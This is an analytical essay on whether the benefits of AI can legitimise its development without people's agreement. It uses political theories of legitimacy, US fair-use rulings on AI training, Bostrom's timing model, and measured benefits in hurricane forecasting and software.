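# Can useful AI make up for a development process people never agreed to?

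## The claim to be judged and the kinds of legitimacy

Companies have built and released AI systems largely without the agreement of the people whose work trained them, the towns that host the data centres, or the many others who bear the risks. Defenders of the companies often reply that the systems help people and that people use them. Political thought has a long history of similar arguments that good results can substitute for permission. Political scientists have mostly examined these arguments about governments, particularly the European Union, whose institutions deliver policies to people who have little direct say in them. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI, though some of it needs adjusting.

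Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a version of the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He said that unless AI did something useful for people, communities and industries, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn energy, a scarce resource, into tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. He had in mind better health and education, a more efficient public sector and more competitive private firms.

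Nadella meant this as a warning to the industry, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that society has already given companies permission, since they can't lose a permission they don't have. The second is that results keep that permission in force, so companies don't have to ask anyone as long as the tokens improve health and schooling. Eric Hal Schwartz made the first assumption explicit in his TechRadar report on the session, *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* (2026), writing that the public had until then broadly accepted cloud companies' use of resources in exchange for productivity, entertainment or convenience. This view leaves open who gave the permission and how someone who objects could withdraw it.

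Nadella has also taken a more modest position than the one at Davos, that the industry does not yet have permission and must earn it. Bureaucrats India's *Nadella says AI industry must earn ‘social permission’* reports that in an earlier interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, he said the industry still had to "earn" the permission to consume energy. At Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *A new approach* (2026), he again spoke of earning permission, this time from the communities around the data centres. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* asked why Microsoft does not simply pay residents a dividend, Nadella was open to the idea and said that "we have to do what it takes to get that permission".

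However, the proposed ways of earning it were still mostly about results. At Build, Nadella listed steady electricity prices, replenished water, local jobs, tax revenue and training. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), a set of pledges from the week before Davos, has much the same list. In it, the company also says it will revise its plans as it learns from the communities, which comes closer to giving them a say.

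Some towns have refused in the meantime. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built*, cites Bloomberg's figure that local opposition stalled $130 billion of American data centre projects in three months. By October, Huamani (2026), in *It's impossible to build without them*, was reporting that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had promised more money and less secrecy. So the permission is at least in dispute. A town can still refuse a building that does not exist yet, but a novelist whose book a company has already used for training cannot refuse in the same way. The idea of keeping or losing permission suits a continuing use of electricity but fits the novelist's case rather badly.

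### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew the basic distinction in 1970. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he begins by asking why anyone in a democracy should have a moral duty to obey a collective decision that goes against their own wishes. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

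Input legitimacy comes from government "by the people". A decision binds people because it came from their own expressed preferences, so they are obeying a rule they made themselves. Output legitimacy comes from government "for the people", where a decision binds people because it serves their common interest. Scharpf bases this second kind on government's ability to deal with problems that people cannot solve alone, through the market, or by voluntary cooperation. People owe obedience in return for having those problems solved. This is a narrower claim than saying that a decision is legitimate because it does good. A defender who borrows the argument for AI would have to say which problem of this kind the companies were solving, and a useful product that people can buy by subscription is not obviously an example.

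Scharpf argues that output legitimacy requires a government for the people to solve problems without abusing its powers at the expense of minorities or individuals, or using them for the special interests of office holders and their clients. He therefore counts constitutional rights, independent courts and accountability to voters among the institutions that secure it. Even by the standard of output legitimacy, then, a large total benefit is not enough if a few people bear the burdens.

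Input legitimacy also has problems. Its purest form is unanimous agreement, which Scharpf traces to the Roman maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* (whoever has consented cannot complain of a wrong). But where interests conflict, seeking everyone's agreement may block every workable solution. AI developers could make a similar point about asking millions of authors for consent. Majority rule avoids this deadlock, but the outvoted minority then needs some reason to trust that the majority will take its welfare into account.

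A process connects the say people have with the results they get. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), the political scientist Vivien Schmidt called the quality of this process throughput legitimacy. She judges it by whether the process works effectively, whether those in charge answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see what is going on, and whether the process is open to the groups it concerns. In her view, accountability requires both transparency and a particular body to scrutinise the decision-makers, as the European Parliament scrutinises the European Commission.

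Suppose a town council closes the high street to cars. The closure has input legitimacy if residents voted for it, or elected councillors who had campaigned on it. It has throughput legitimacy if the council published its traffic counts, listened to the shopkeepers and bus drivers, and kept the councillor who owns the nearby car park out of the decision. It has output legitimacy if the street becomes safer, the shops do well, and no one group, such as disabled residents who can no longer reach the chemist, bears the whole burden.

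Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about public authorities, not companies. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that their vocabulary still applies because AI systems already govern in practice when they rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims under rules that a private firm wrote. That seems right for deployed systems that make decisions about people, but it is less clear for how companies made those systems. A firm that copies a novel into a training set does not order the novelist to do anything. The question is whether the firm had the right to copy the novel, and the three kinds of legitimacy help answer it only if "legitimacy" covers a right to act as well as a right to rule.

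### Whether one kind can make up for another

Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and that participation can partly make up for mediocre results. A high street that turns out well could then partly make up for the lack of a vote. Scholars have often defended the EU this way. On Schmidt's reading, Scharpf thinks a democracy needs both participation and good results, but concludes that the EU has to rely on its results because it has no directly elected government and Europeans lack a strong common identity.

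Throughput works differently in Schmidt's account. A well-run process doesn't make up for bad results or the lack of a say, and people hardly notice it. But a corrupt, secretive or incompetent process discredits everything around it. Her examples include the Santer Commission of the 1990s, where a scandal over nepotism and abusive contracts obscured the Commission's successful negotiations towards the euro. One commissioner had given her personal dentist a large contract for research on HIV. These examples are illustrations from politics, not measurements. If the pattern also holds for companies, a defence of AI that cites only results is vulnerable to revelations about how the companies worked.

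Abiri more firmly rejects the idea that being useful can give someone authority, at least when the power is private. Social media platforms widened access to an audience and made it easier to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Abiri argues that such bodies can justify how a company moderates, but not why it should hold that power.

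*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some support to the other side. Participants, mostly students, earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it as a tax that went to charity. By default, the recipient was picked at random from a list of ten organisations. For a small payment, participants could move to a regime that gave them some influence over the choice. Under one regime the most popular organisation received all the money, under another the top three shared it, and under the third every organisation received a share in line with its votes. Participants were willing to pay more for regimes that offered more influence, and those with more influence also paid their tax more faithfully.

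That looks like a desire to have a say. But most participants also believed, correctly, that the others would pick organisations acceptable to them. Engel and his co-authors concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred. If that is generally true, people who get good results would have less reason to mind not having a say. However, a say matters most to people who expect others to choose against them, and this experiment included few such people.

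Results can also turn bad. Average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, according to *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*, a discussion paper from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies. The figures fit two readings. Someone who thinks good results can make up for people having no say may answer that results had supported the EU well enough until the crisis. A sceptic will reply that such support lasts only as long as the results are good, whereas people who chose a government have some reason to accept its authority in bad years too.

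### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Part of this dispute arises because "legitimacy" has two meanings. In the moral sense, it is the right to exercise power or to act in a certain way, whatever people think. It can also mean people's belief that a power or decision is rightful. This is called perceived legitimacy, and surveys and experiments measure it. Engel accepts both uses and recommends keeping them apart. Schmidt's definition combines them, covering both what citizens accept and what is acceptable to them. Abiri deliberately writes about belief alone, so his argument that useful platforms lacked legitimacy is strictly about perceived legitimacy.

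The high street example shows that a decision can have perceived legitimacy without being legitimate, and the reverse. Suppose the council closed the road because a property developer bribed it, and hid the bribe. Residents who like the quiet street and assume that the council acted properly would see the decision as legitimate when it wasn't. If the council had instead held a fair vote, published everything and taken no money, the decision would be legitimate, but hardly anyone would think so if most of the town believed a false rumour of a bribe.

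Belief still matters a good deal in practice, because people who regard an authority as rightful are more willing to comply and cooperate, and a regulator has reason to care about that. But a poll showing that most people are content with AI companies would be as consistent with the town in the first story as with a town that has an honest council. A defender needs an argument beyond the poll to establish a right.

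### The claim in premises

Four more terms help set out that argument. *Consent* is a person's informed and free permission for something that would otherwise wrong them, such as a patient's agreement to surgery. *Collective authorisation* is permission that a political body gives on behalf of everyone it represents. In Engel's summary, German constitutional law requires a statute whenever the state interferes with freedom or property, so that the permission comes from the voters through parliament. *Performance legitimacy* is a government's claim to rule because it delivers growth, security or services, a claim familiar from authoritarian states. *Retrospective voting* is voters' habit of rewarding or punishing those in office for how things went under them, and it is the closest a democracy comes to approval after the fact.

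With these in hand, the defence of AI comes down to three premises.

1. **The systems benefit people.** The benefit that counts here is the attributable benefit, the part that would not exist if the companies had sought agreement first. If a company could have asked and still built nearly the same system, most of the good the system does is no argument for having skipped the question. Working out which benefits depended on skipping agreement tests this premise.

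2. **People approve.** The usual evidence is that they use the systems, tell pollsters they are satisfied, or decline to vote for politicians who would restrict them. Two steps test it. One checks how far good results change people's view of a bad procedure, and the other judges what performance, use and votes really say about approval.

3. **Benefit or approval supplies the right that agreement would have given.** The "or" matters, because a defender may rely on either. Whether benefit is enough depends on whether it can ever give a right to act without consent, and a comparison with governments that rest on results shows how such a claim has fared elsewhere. Whether approval is enough depends on whether later approval can stand in for consent.

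The first two premises are factual and the third is moral, so no amount of evidence for the first two can establish the third. The conclusion is also ambiguous about timing. A defender may mean that the companies had the right to act when they did, or only that they have since gained the right to continue. The second claim is easier to defend, but it would leave a past wrong for someone to put right, and a remedy would have to be chosen.

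All of this assumes that agreement was missing and that the companies needed it. A defender could argue, for instance, that nobody needs permission to read a public web page, and that a company that wronged no one has nothing to make up for. So the judgement has to begin with what the companies did without agreement and whose agreement, if anyone's, they needed.

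## Identify what was done without agreement, and whose agreement was owed

Complaints about missing consent often cover everything AI companies do. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of never asking the public's permission, and applies the charge to chatbots, the junk flooding the internet, pollution, the use of everything online for profit, and possible job losses. Defenders often weigh better medicine or cheaper software against the whole list.

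The people behind these complaints may have little in common. They could include a novelist whose book is in a training set, a family living next to a data centre, and someone who has never opened a chatbot but could die if an AI system helped a terrorist make a pathogen. Permission from one of them would not count as permission from the others. Judging each act separately is easier than reaching a single verdict on "AI development", which will probably be wrong about somebody.

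| Act | People affected | Individual consent | Collective authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books, articles and pictures for training | Authors, artists, publishers | Needed, unless the law makes an exception | Legislatures decide the exceptions |
| Collecting personal data for training | Anyone whose posts, photographs or voice are online | Often needed, but some laws allow other grounds | Legislatures decide the other grounds |
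| Releasing a system to the public | Users, competitors, workers, people whom the system judges or imitates | Needed from users and from people it imitates, not from competitors | General law is enough for most products, but not for systems that decide about people |
| Building a data centre | Neighbours, and others who share the water supply and the power grid | Needed only from owners of the land | Needed from local government and from whoever governs the grid and the water |
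| Imposing a grave risk | Possibly everyone, including people who use no AI | Impossible to get from everyone | Needed, if anything is |

Data centres are the simplest case. The landowner sold willingly, and individual neighbours can't veto the building, just as they couldn't veto a supermarket. A council or zoning board decides for them. But a council represents only its own residents, and a large data centre can raise electricity bills for people across a region who can't vote there. Secrecy, which the large companies have recently promised to reduce, also weakened the permission councils gave, because a council can't meaningfully authorise what it doesn't know about.

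Personal data is more difficult. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) starts from medical ethics, where consent counts only if the patient is informed, free to refuse and able to decide. Companies that scrape the web, copying pages in bulk with software, give people no notice. Clearview AI, for example, gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites for a facial recognition tool that police forces used. Yet processing personal data without consent is not always illegal, because the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, allows it on several other grounds.

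Asking would not have solved everything either. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to let a company use her recordings for audiobooks. The same model could later imitate her endorsing a politician, a use she could not have foreseen. If she then withdraws her consent, the company can delete the recordings, but their influence stays in the model unless the company retrains it, and perhaps even then. These problems seem a poor reason to reject consent as the standard for training data, since a company should still tell people about the first use even if they can't foresee every later one.

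How much permission a release needs depends on what the system does. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", under which communities would help to set the aims of AI systems, the rules for their data and the risks they may run. They reason that AI increasingly works as infrastructure, shaping who gets a loan or a university place, and that democracies should give people a say in decisions that affect them. Their scale of participation puts people who only use a service and fill in occasional surveys on the lowest step. The argument is persuasive for a system that screens benefit claims, but much less so for an app that drafts birthday messages, which anyone can ignore.

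### The case that nobody had to ask

A defender can accept these distinctions and still say that nobody had a right to be asked about most of what AI companies did. Carmakers did not consult blacksmiths, and a supermarket that opens opposite a grocer doesn't need the grocer's permission, even if it ruins him. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose in a fair competition really do suffer but have no right to be protected from that suffering. Most people can accept this rule because they benefit from it as customers, and often as competitors.

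There is also a practical argument, which is Scharpf's worry about unanimous decisions on a far larger scale. If inventors needed the agreement of everyone they affected, anyone could veto a technology that affected everybody, and someone would have vetoed railways and the printing press.

Both arguments are right but limited. Mill made an exception for winners who use force, fraud or treachery, so his rule depends on how the winner competed. An AI company doesn't need illustrators' permission to sell pictures, but it may have needed their permission to copy their pictures into the product that now competes with them. The veto argument is an objection only to requiring every individual's consent, not to a majority vote in parliament.

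Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, answered the defence in a 2024 essay on whether AI companies should have asked permission. She accepts that a few people decided on many great inventions alone, but doubts that this was right. Societies may have put up with it because they admired great men or expected technology to solve their problems. Before the printing press and the telegraph, they could hardly have consulted the public anyway. She thinks voters should settle the general direction but not the technical details. For example, they could decide whether governments enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards.

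Her main reply is that earlier inventions did harm but did not threaten to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species. She argues that governments have rightly sought democratic input and global oversight for the few technologies that dangerous, and she cites the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. She also denies that progress is unstoppable. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) in the 1970s, and human cloning has not gone ahead.

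These precedents are weaker than they look. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and used it more than twenty years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments controlled the technology late, and nobody had asked the public first. In the DNA case, the people who decided were mainly the scientists themselves. The examples do show that collective control is possible, which answers the claim that innovation can't be stopped. Whether AI companies needed permission is a separate, moral question.

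Samuel addresses whose agreement was owed by quoting an old Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all. The principle is more plausible when limited to risks that are grave, irreversible, and imposed on people who never chose them, because taken literally it would also require a vote on the price of bread. A customer can return a bad product, and a court can compensate a grocer whose rival cheated him. But nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most people, so permission to run that risk has to come beforehand.

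The Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024), a policy brief by Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental work. Safety rules for building AGI assume that companies may build it. Lazar and Pascal think a democracy must first decide whether to allow the attempt, and their initial answer is that it should not. They reason that citizens should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives, and that AGI could disrupt their economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. OpenAI's Sam Altman once seemed to share this concern. In remarks that Truthdig quotes, he spoke of people electing representatives to a governance board, because in their place he would resent a few insiders getting to "decide what happens to me".

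The defender can reasonably answer that the companies had collective authorisation all along, in the form of ordinary liberty. In a free country people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and the law did not forbid training a large model. Even the German requirement of a statute, which Engel describes, binds the state and not a software firm. This argument is convincing for a new word processor but harder to accept for a danger that legislators had barely heard of, because we cannot infer from their silence what they would have decided.

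Samuel and the defender are also largely talking about different acts. Samuel accepts narrow AI, systems built for one task such as translation, but objects to attempts to build AGI. The freedom to compete supports releasing ordinary products, while the size of the risk counts against building something that could endanger everybody. These acts have become harder to separate because the general-purpose models that companies sell for everyday tasks are also their steps towards AGI. A regulator can still treat them differently by letting a company keep selling its current model but requiring permission before it builds a much stronger one.

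Neither side has said much that helps the novelist, whose complaint is about copying.

### What counts as useful in the copyright cases

On copying, American courts have started to give answers, and they are especially relevant here because usefulness is part of the legal test. Normally a person needs the owner's permission to copy a protected work. Fair use is an exception that makes some copying lawful without it. Since Congress wrote the exception into the Copyright Act, it is a case of collective authorisation taking the place of individual consent. Judges weigh four factors, which Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* lists:

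- The purpose and character of the use. Judges look favourably on a "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. Commercial use counts against the copier.
- The nature of the work. Novels and other creative works get more protection than factual ones.
- How much the copier took, compared with what the purpose required.
- The effect on the market for the original work, or on its value.

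Courts came to consider public benefit in this test gradually. According to *Fairer Public Benefit in Copyright Law* (Levendowski Tepski, 2025), a court first expressly considered it in 1966, and the Supreme Court made it a required consideration in *Google v. Oracle*, a dispute over software code. The Court said that courts "must take into account the public benefits the copying will likely produce". Levendowski Tepski finds that judges in the main technology cases valued expression, knowledge, entertainment, competition and efficiency, but rarely weighed the harms against these benefits. Some judges excused AI systems as efficient even though the systems invaded privacy or were biased. The Supreme Court's wording may also be too narrow for a defender of AI, because it refers only to benefits from the copying, and a company may do a great deal of good unrelated to what it copied.

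*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, shows why it matters to separate the acts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, according to the legal newsletter IP Update. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic put all the copies in a central library meant to hold "all the books in the world" and picked sets of books from it for training. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Judge William Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses, as the authors who sued had asked, and also separated the library's bought books from its pirated ones.

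The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* sets out Alsup's different answers factor by factor. He found that training was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who studies many books to write something new, and thought that copying whole books was reasonable because training needs large amounts of good text. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing text. Alsup refused to count two harms to them: competing works that such models might produce in large numbers, and fees they might have earned by licensing their books for training. He found that scanning the bought books was also fair use, because it saved space, made them searchable and put no extra copies into circulation. All four factors weighed against Anthropic for the pirated library.

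Could the training excuse the piracy that supplied it? Alsup doubted it. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that pirating books which a company could have bought was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company used them at once for a transformative purpose and then threw them away. He did not need to rest the case on so broad a rule. Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again, so training could not explain why it still had them. (Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.)

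Alsup ranked the technology among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes, but that did not help Anthropic defend its pirated library. The purpose of a particular set of copies helped Anthropic's case, and Alsup did not add up the good that Claude had done for its users.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI company. Fenwick reports that both judges found training transformative and found that the authors had failed to show harm to their market. But Chhabria thought market harm mattered more than purpose, and accused Alsup of brushing it aside. Alsup had likened authors' complaints about competition from AI to complaints about schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria thought this a bad comparison, because a school does not enable one person to produce countless competing works. He expected that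 training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, but Meta won largely because the authors who sued it had brought too little evidence.

The judges also differed on which acts to judge separately. Meta, like Anthropic, had taken books from pirate libraries, and Chhabria judged the downloading by its eventual purpose, which was training. Alsup held that acquiring and keeping the books needed its own justification. This choice can decide a case, because a bad act is easier to excuse when it is treated as a step towards a good one. A sensible test is whether the company could have done one act without the other. Anthropic could have trained on bought books without pirating any, so the piracy and the training deserve separate judgement. There is little point in separating training on a book from copying it, since the training required a copy.

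### The ROSS ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. Contractors wrote around 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, graded from great to irrelevant. The contractors based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. ROSS then sold its search engine as a rival to Westlaw.

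ROSS told the court that its copying had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). In March 2026 it added a national security argument, writing in a letter that the government relies on AI models and that the models need training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

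Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) ruled against ROSS and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews her reasoning. ROSS had pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. The court replied that Westlaw used headnotes to help people find the law and that ROSS had used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the copying was barely transformative. ROSS could also have written its questions from the free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS took only a small share of Westlaw's headnotes, but that did not help its case because it had needed none of them. The market factor also went against ROSS because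 it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, whose decision the Third Circuit upheld, had answered the argument from public benefit in his *Memorandum Opinion* of February 2025. He reasoned that the public could already read the court opinions and had no right to Thomson Reuters's own way of breaking them down, and that the prospect of being paid encouraged people to make useful tools like Westlaw. A defender of AI should take this seriously, because the works that a company copies are useful too, and fewer people may make them if anyone can take them.

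Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own, and Brinsa warns against treating the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the opposite view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. A chatbot that can write a poem or debug a program differs more in purpose from a novel than ROSS did from Westlaw, so its maker has a better claim to a new purpose. But the maker would still have to address Chhabria's worry that the chatbot's output could crowd out the novels.

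The judges in these cases therefore counted usefulness in the copier's favor only if the copying served a purpose that the original did not and the copier needed what it took. Even then, damage to the market for the original could outweigh the benefit. A product's general value to society was not enough. These findings are about legal permission in one country, and a novelist who loses in court may still have a moral complaint. But the judges' questions are also good ones to ask about the moral claim.

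### Letting one defence cover several acts

The common mistake at this step is to defend one act and treat the others as defended too. Anthropic did something like this when it argued that training excused its pirated library. A company does it when it answers a town's worries about water by citing how many people use its chatbot, or an author's objection by citing the jobs at its data centre. Using the chatbot may amount to tacit consent, but users can consent only for themselves.

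The mistake is easy to make because the finished product depends on a long chain of acts, and each seems to deserve some credit. Court victories encourage it. In the pending litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) accuses the defendants of treating earlier fair use decisions as if they settled whole categories of copying. The group has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the Supreme Court wants judges to decide fair use on the facts of each case. A ruling that one company could train on books it had bought does not show that another could train on books it had pirated, and it has no bearing on where either may build.

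Critics make the reverse mistake when they treat a wrong done to one group as a wrong done to others. Anthropic's piracy did not make it wrong to offer people a chatbot, and a town that voted for a data centre after an honest debate does not have a grievance just because authors do.

In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Altman asked whether his interviewer, Jarvis, would push a button to stop AI if that meant we would never cure all diseases or give every child a very good education. Jarvis asked whether Altman would push it if there were a five per cent chance that AI would end the world, and Altman said he would push a button to slow it down. Cures and schooling are good reasons to use AI in medicine and teaching, but they don't show that a company may expose everyone to such a risk without asking them.

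## Work out which benefits depended on skipping agreement

The cures Altman describes are a weaker argument than they seem, even apart from the risk, because companies might have found most of them even if they had asked for agreement first. Suppose a builder puts up a clinic without planning permission, which the council would have granted in three months. The clinic may treat people for decades, but skipping the application gained patients only three months of treatment.

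The total benefit of an AI system is what the world would lose if the system had never existed, but many people who complain about missing agreement aren't proposing to go without the system. They can accept that it might have come later or worked a little less well if its maker had asked first.

The attributable benefit is therefore a subtraction: the benefit under the process that the company followed, minus the benefit under a process with agreement. Skipping agreement can also cause losses, such as licence fees that authors never received, and these have to come off too:

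net attributable benefit = (actual benefit − benefit with agreement) − losses that skipping caused

### An invented example

Suppose the maker of a system asked nobody for permission, and the system yielded 10 units of benefit a year for five years. If the maker had asked, the system would have started a year late and, with less data to learn from, yielded 9 units a year for the remaining four. Not asking also did 6 units of harm to outsiders.

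| Step | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit without asking | 5 years × 10 | 50 |
| Benefit with permission | 4 years × 9 | 36 |
| Attributable benefit | 50 − 36 | 14 |
| After losses to outsiders | 14 − 6 | 8 |
| If asking would also have averted harm worth 10 | 8 − 10 | −2 |

A defender who cites the 50 units is claiming about 3.6 times the benefit of skipping agreement, which was 14 units. The gap tends to widen with time. If the system ran for ten years, the total would double to 100, but the benefit of skipping agreement would rise only to 19, because the lost year happens only once.

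The harm in the last row might be a fault that a public hearing would have revealed, such as a system wrongly stopping disabled people's benefits. It must be separate from the 6 units already deducted, or the sum includes it twice. Losses that would have happened anyway don't belong in the sum. If a translator would have lost customers to the system with or without permission, her loss is real, but skipping agreement didn't cause it.

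If people would have refused, the benefit with agreement is zero, so all 50 units are attributable to skipping agreement. The calculation oddly makes skipping agreement look most valuable where people objected most. The arithmetic is correct, but a defender who relies on it has to admit that the company overrode a refusal, which is harder to excuse than impatience.

Companies sometimes reply that a less scrupulous rival would have gone ahead if they had waited. If so, the public would have got most of the benefit from the rival, and the company added little by not asking for people's agreement.

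### What asking would have changed

Nobody can observe the process that didn't happen, so the benefits it would have produced have to be estimated from comparisons, and training data offers a few. Schweter and Genêt (2025) argue in *The German Commons* that getting consent from the original authors is not feasible at web scale. If so, a company that had to ask every author could not have used the web as AI companies did.

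It could still have used text that is out of copyright or that its owners had already released under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, and two language models trained on it. Each model has seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They perform about as well as models of similar size, such as Meta's Llama 1 and 2, that were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing.

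Small models may lose little quality when trained only on permitted text. That is weak evidence about today's leading systems, which are much larger and may need more text than open licences can supply. But their makers could have paid for some of that text. By pirating books, for example, Anthropic mainly saved the purchase price and some time.

### The case for speed

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a short delay in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to many avoidable deaths. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might cure diseases and even reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a heart patient who is also in danger without the operation, while critics compare it to Russian roulette.

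His simplest model considers only people alive today. It gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. That startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33 per cent.

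The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but asking permission may only delay a company. Bostrom's later models fit the question better because they allow for the risk falling as safety research advances and calculate how long to wait. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, but when it is higher, waiting is often better, typically for less than ten years. A public decision that took a year or two could happen during that wait without adding to it.

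For many settings of the model, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The pause would be a natural time to ask people for their agreement, but the system would already exist by then.

Some people whose lives are included in the model don't want faster AI development. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

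The 170,000 deaths a day are also a total, and a defender needs to know how many of them a particular delay would cause. If asking for agreement took a year, and the AI would have prevented one in a hundred of that year's roughly 62 million deaths, the delay would cause about 620,000 deaths, which would be a terrible loss. If asking took a month and the product was an app that drafts emails, the delay would cause almost no deaths.

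The argument therefore needs evidence of how long asking people to agree would have taken, how many deaths the system would have prevented in that time, and whether haste made an accident more likely. For lost discoveries, it also needs evidence that the later steps would keep up. For example, a drug that AI finds a year sooner reaches patients a year sooner only if clinical trials and regulators keep pace.

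### Who gains and who pays

Output legitimacy concerns everyone a decision affects, so a defender also has to say what different people gain and lose, including people who aren't customers.

Better hurricane forecasting is one of AI's clearest measured benefits, and it reaches people who have never used a chatbot. Google DeepMind's researchers found that their model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day can matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to evacuate.

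*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports a check by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Franklin compared forecasts with what storms did in the 2026 season up to 6 September. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the storms' paths up to 30 per cent more accurately than the center's official forecasts. It was about as accurate as the official forecasts in predicting their strength.

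This benefit, though, does almost nothing to justify skipping agreement. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP that the AI models learned from a baseline built with physics-based models, and DeepMind did not need anyone's novels for that training. A company that argued that forecasting depends on the same data centres as its other products would have to show that the disputed data centres were necessary. Data centres also harm coastal towns. AFP reports that developers plan to power many new ones with natural gas, which adds to the warming that strengthens hurricanes.

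In software, the size of the benefit depends on where one measures it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

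The full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, raised coding activity by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. Someone still has to review and finish the code. More new apps appeared in the main app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

The public has therefore gained much less so far than the 180 per cent suggests. The figures leave out software that firms write for their own use, and good new apps may take time to find users. Still, the same bottlenecks limit how much the public would have lost if developers had asked for agreement. If much better coding tools have added only modestly to finished software, using slightly worse ones, built only from code whose owners had agreed, would probably have reduced that gain only a little.

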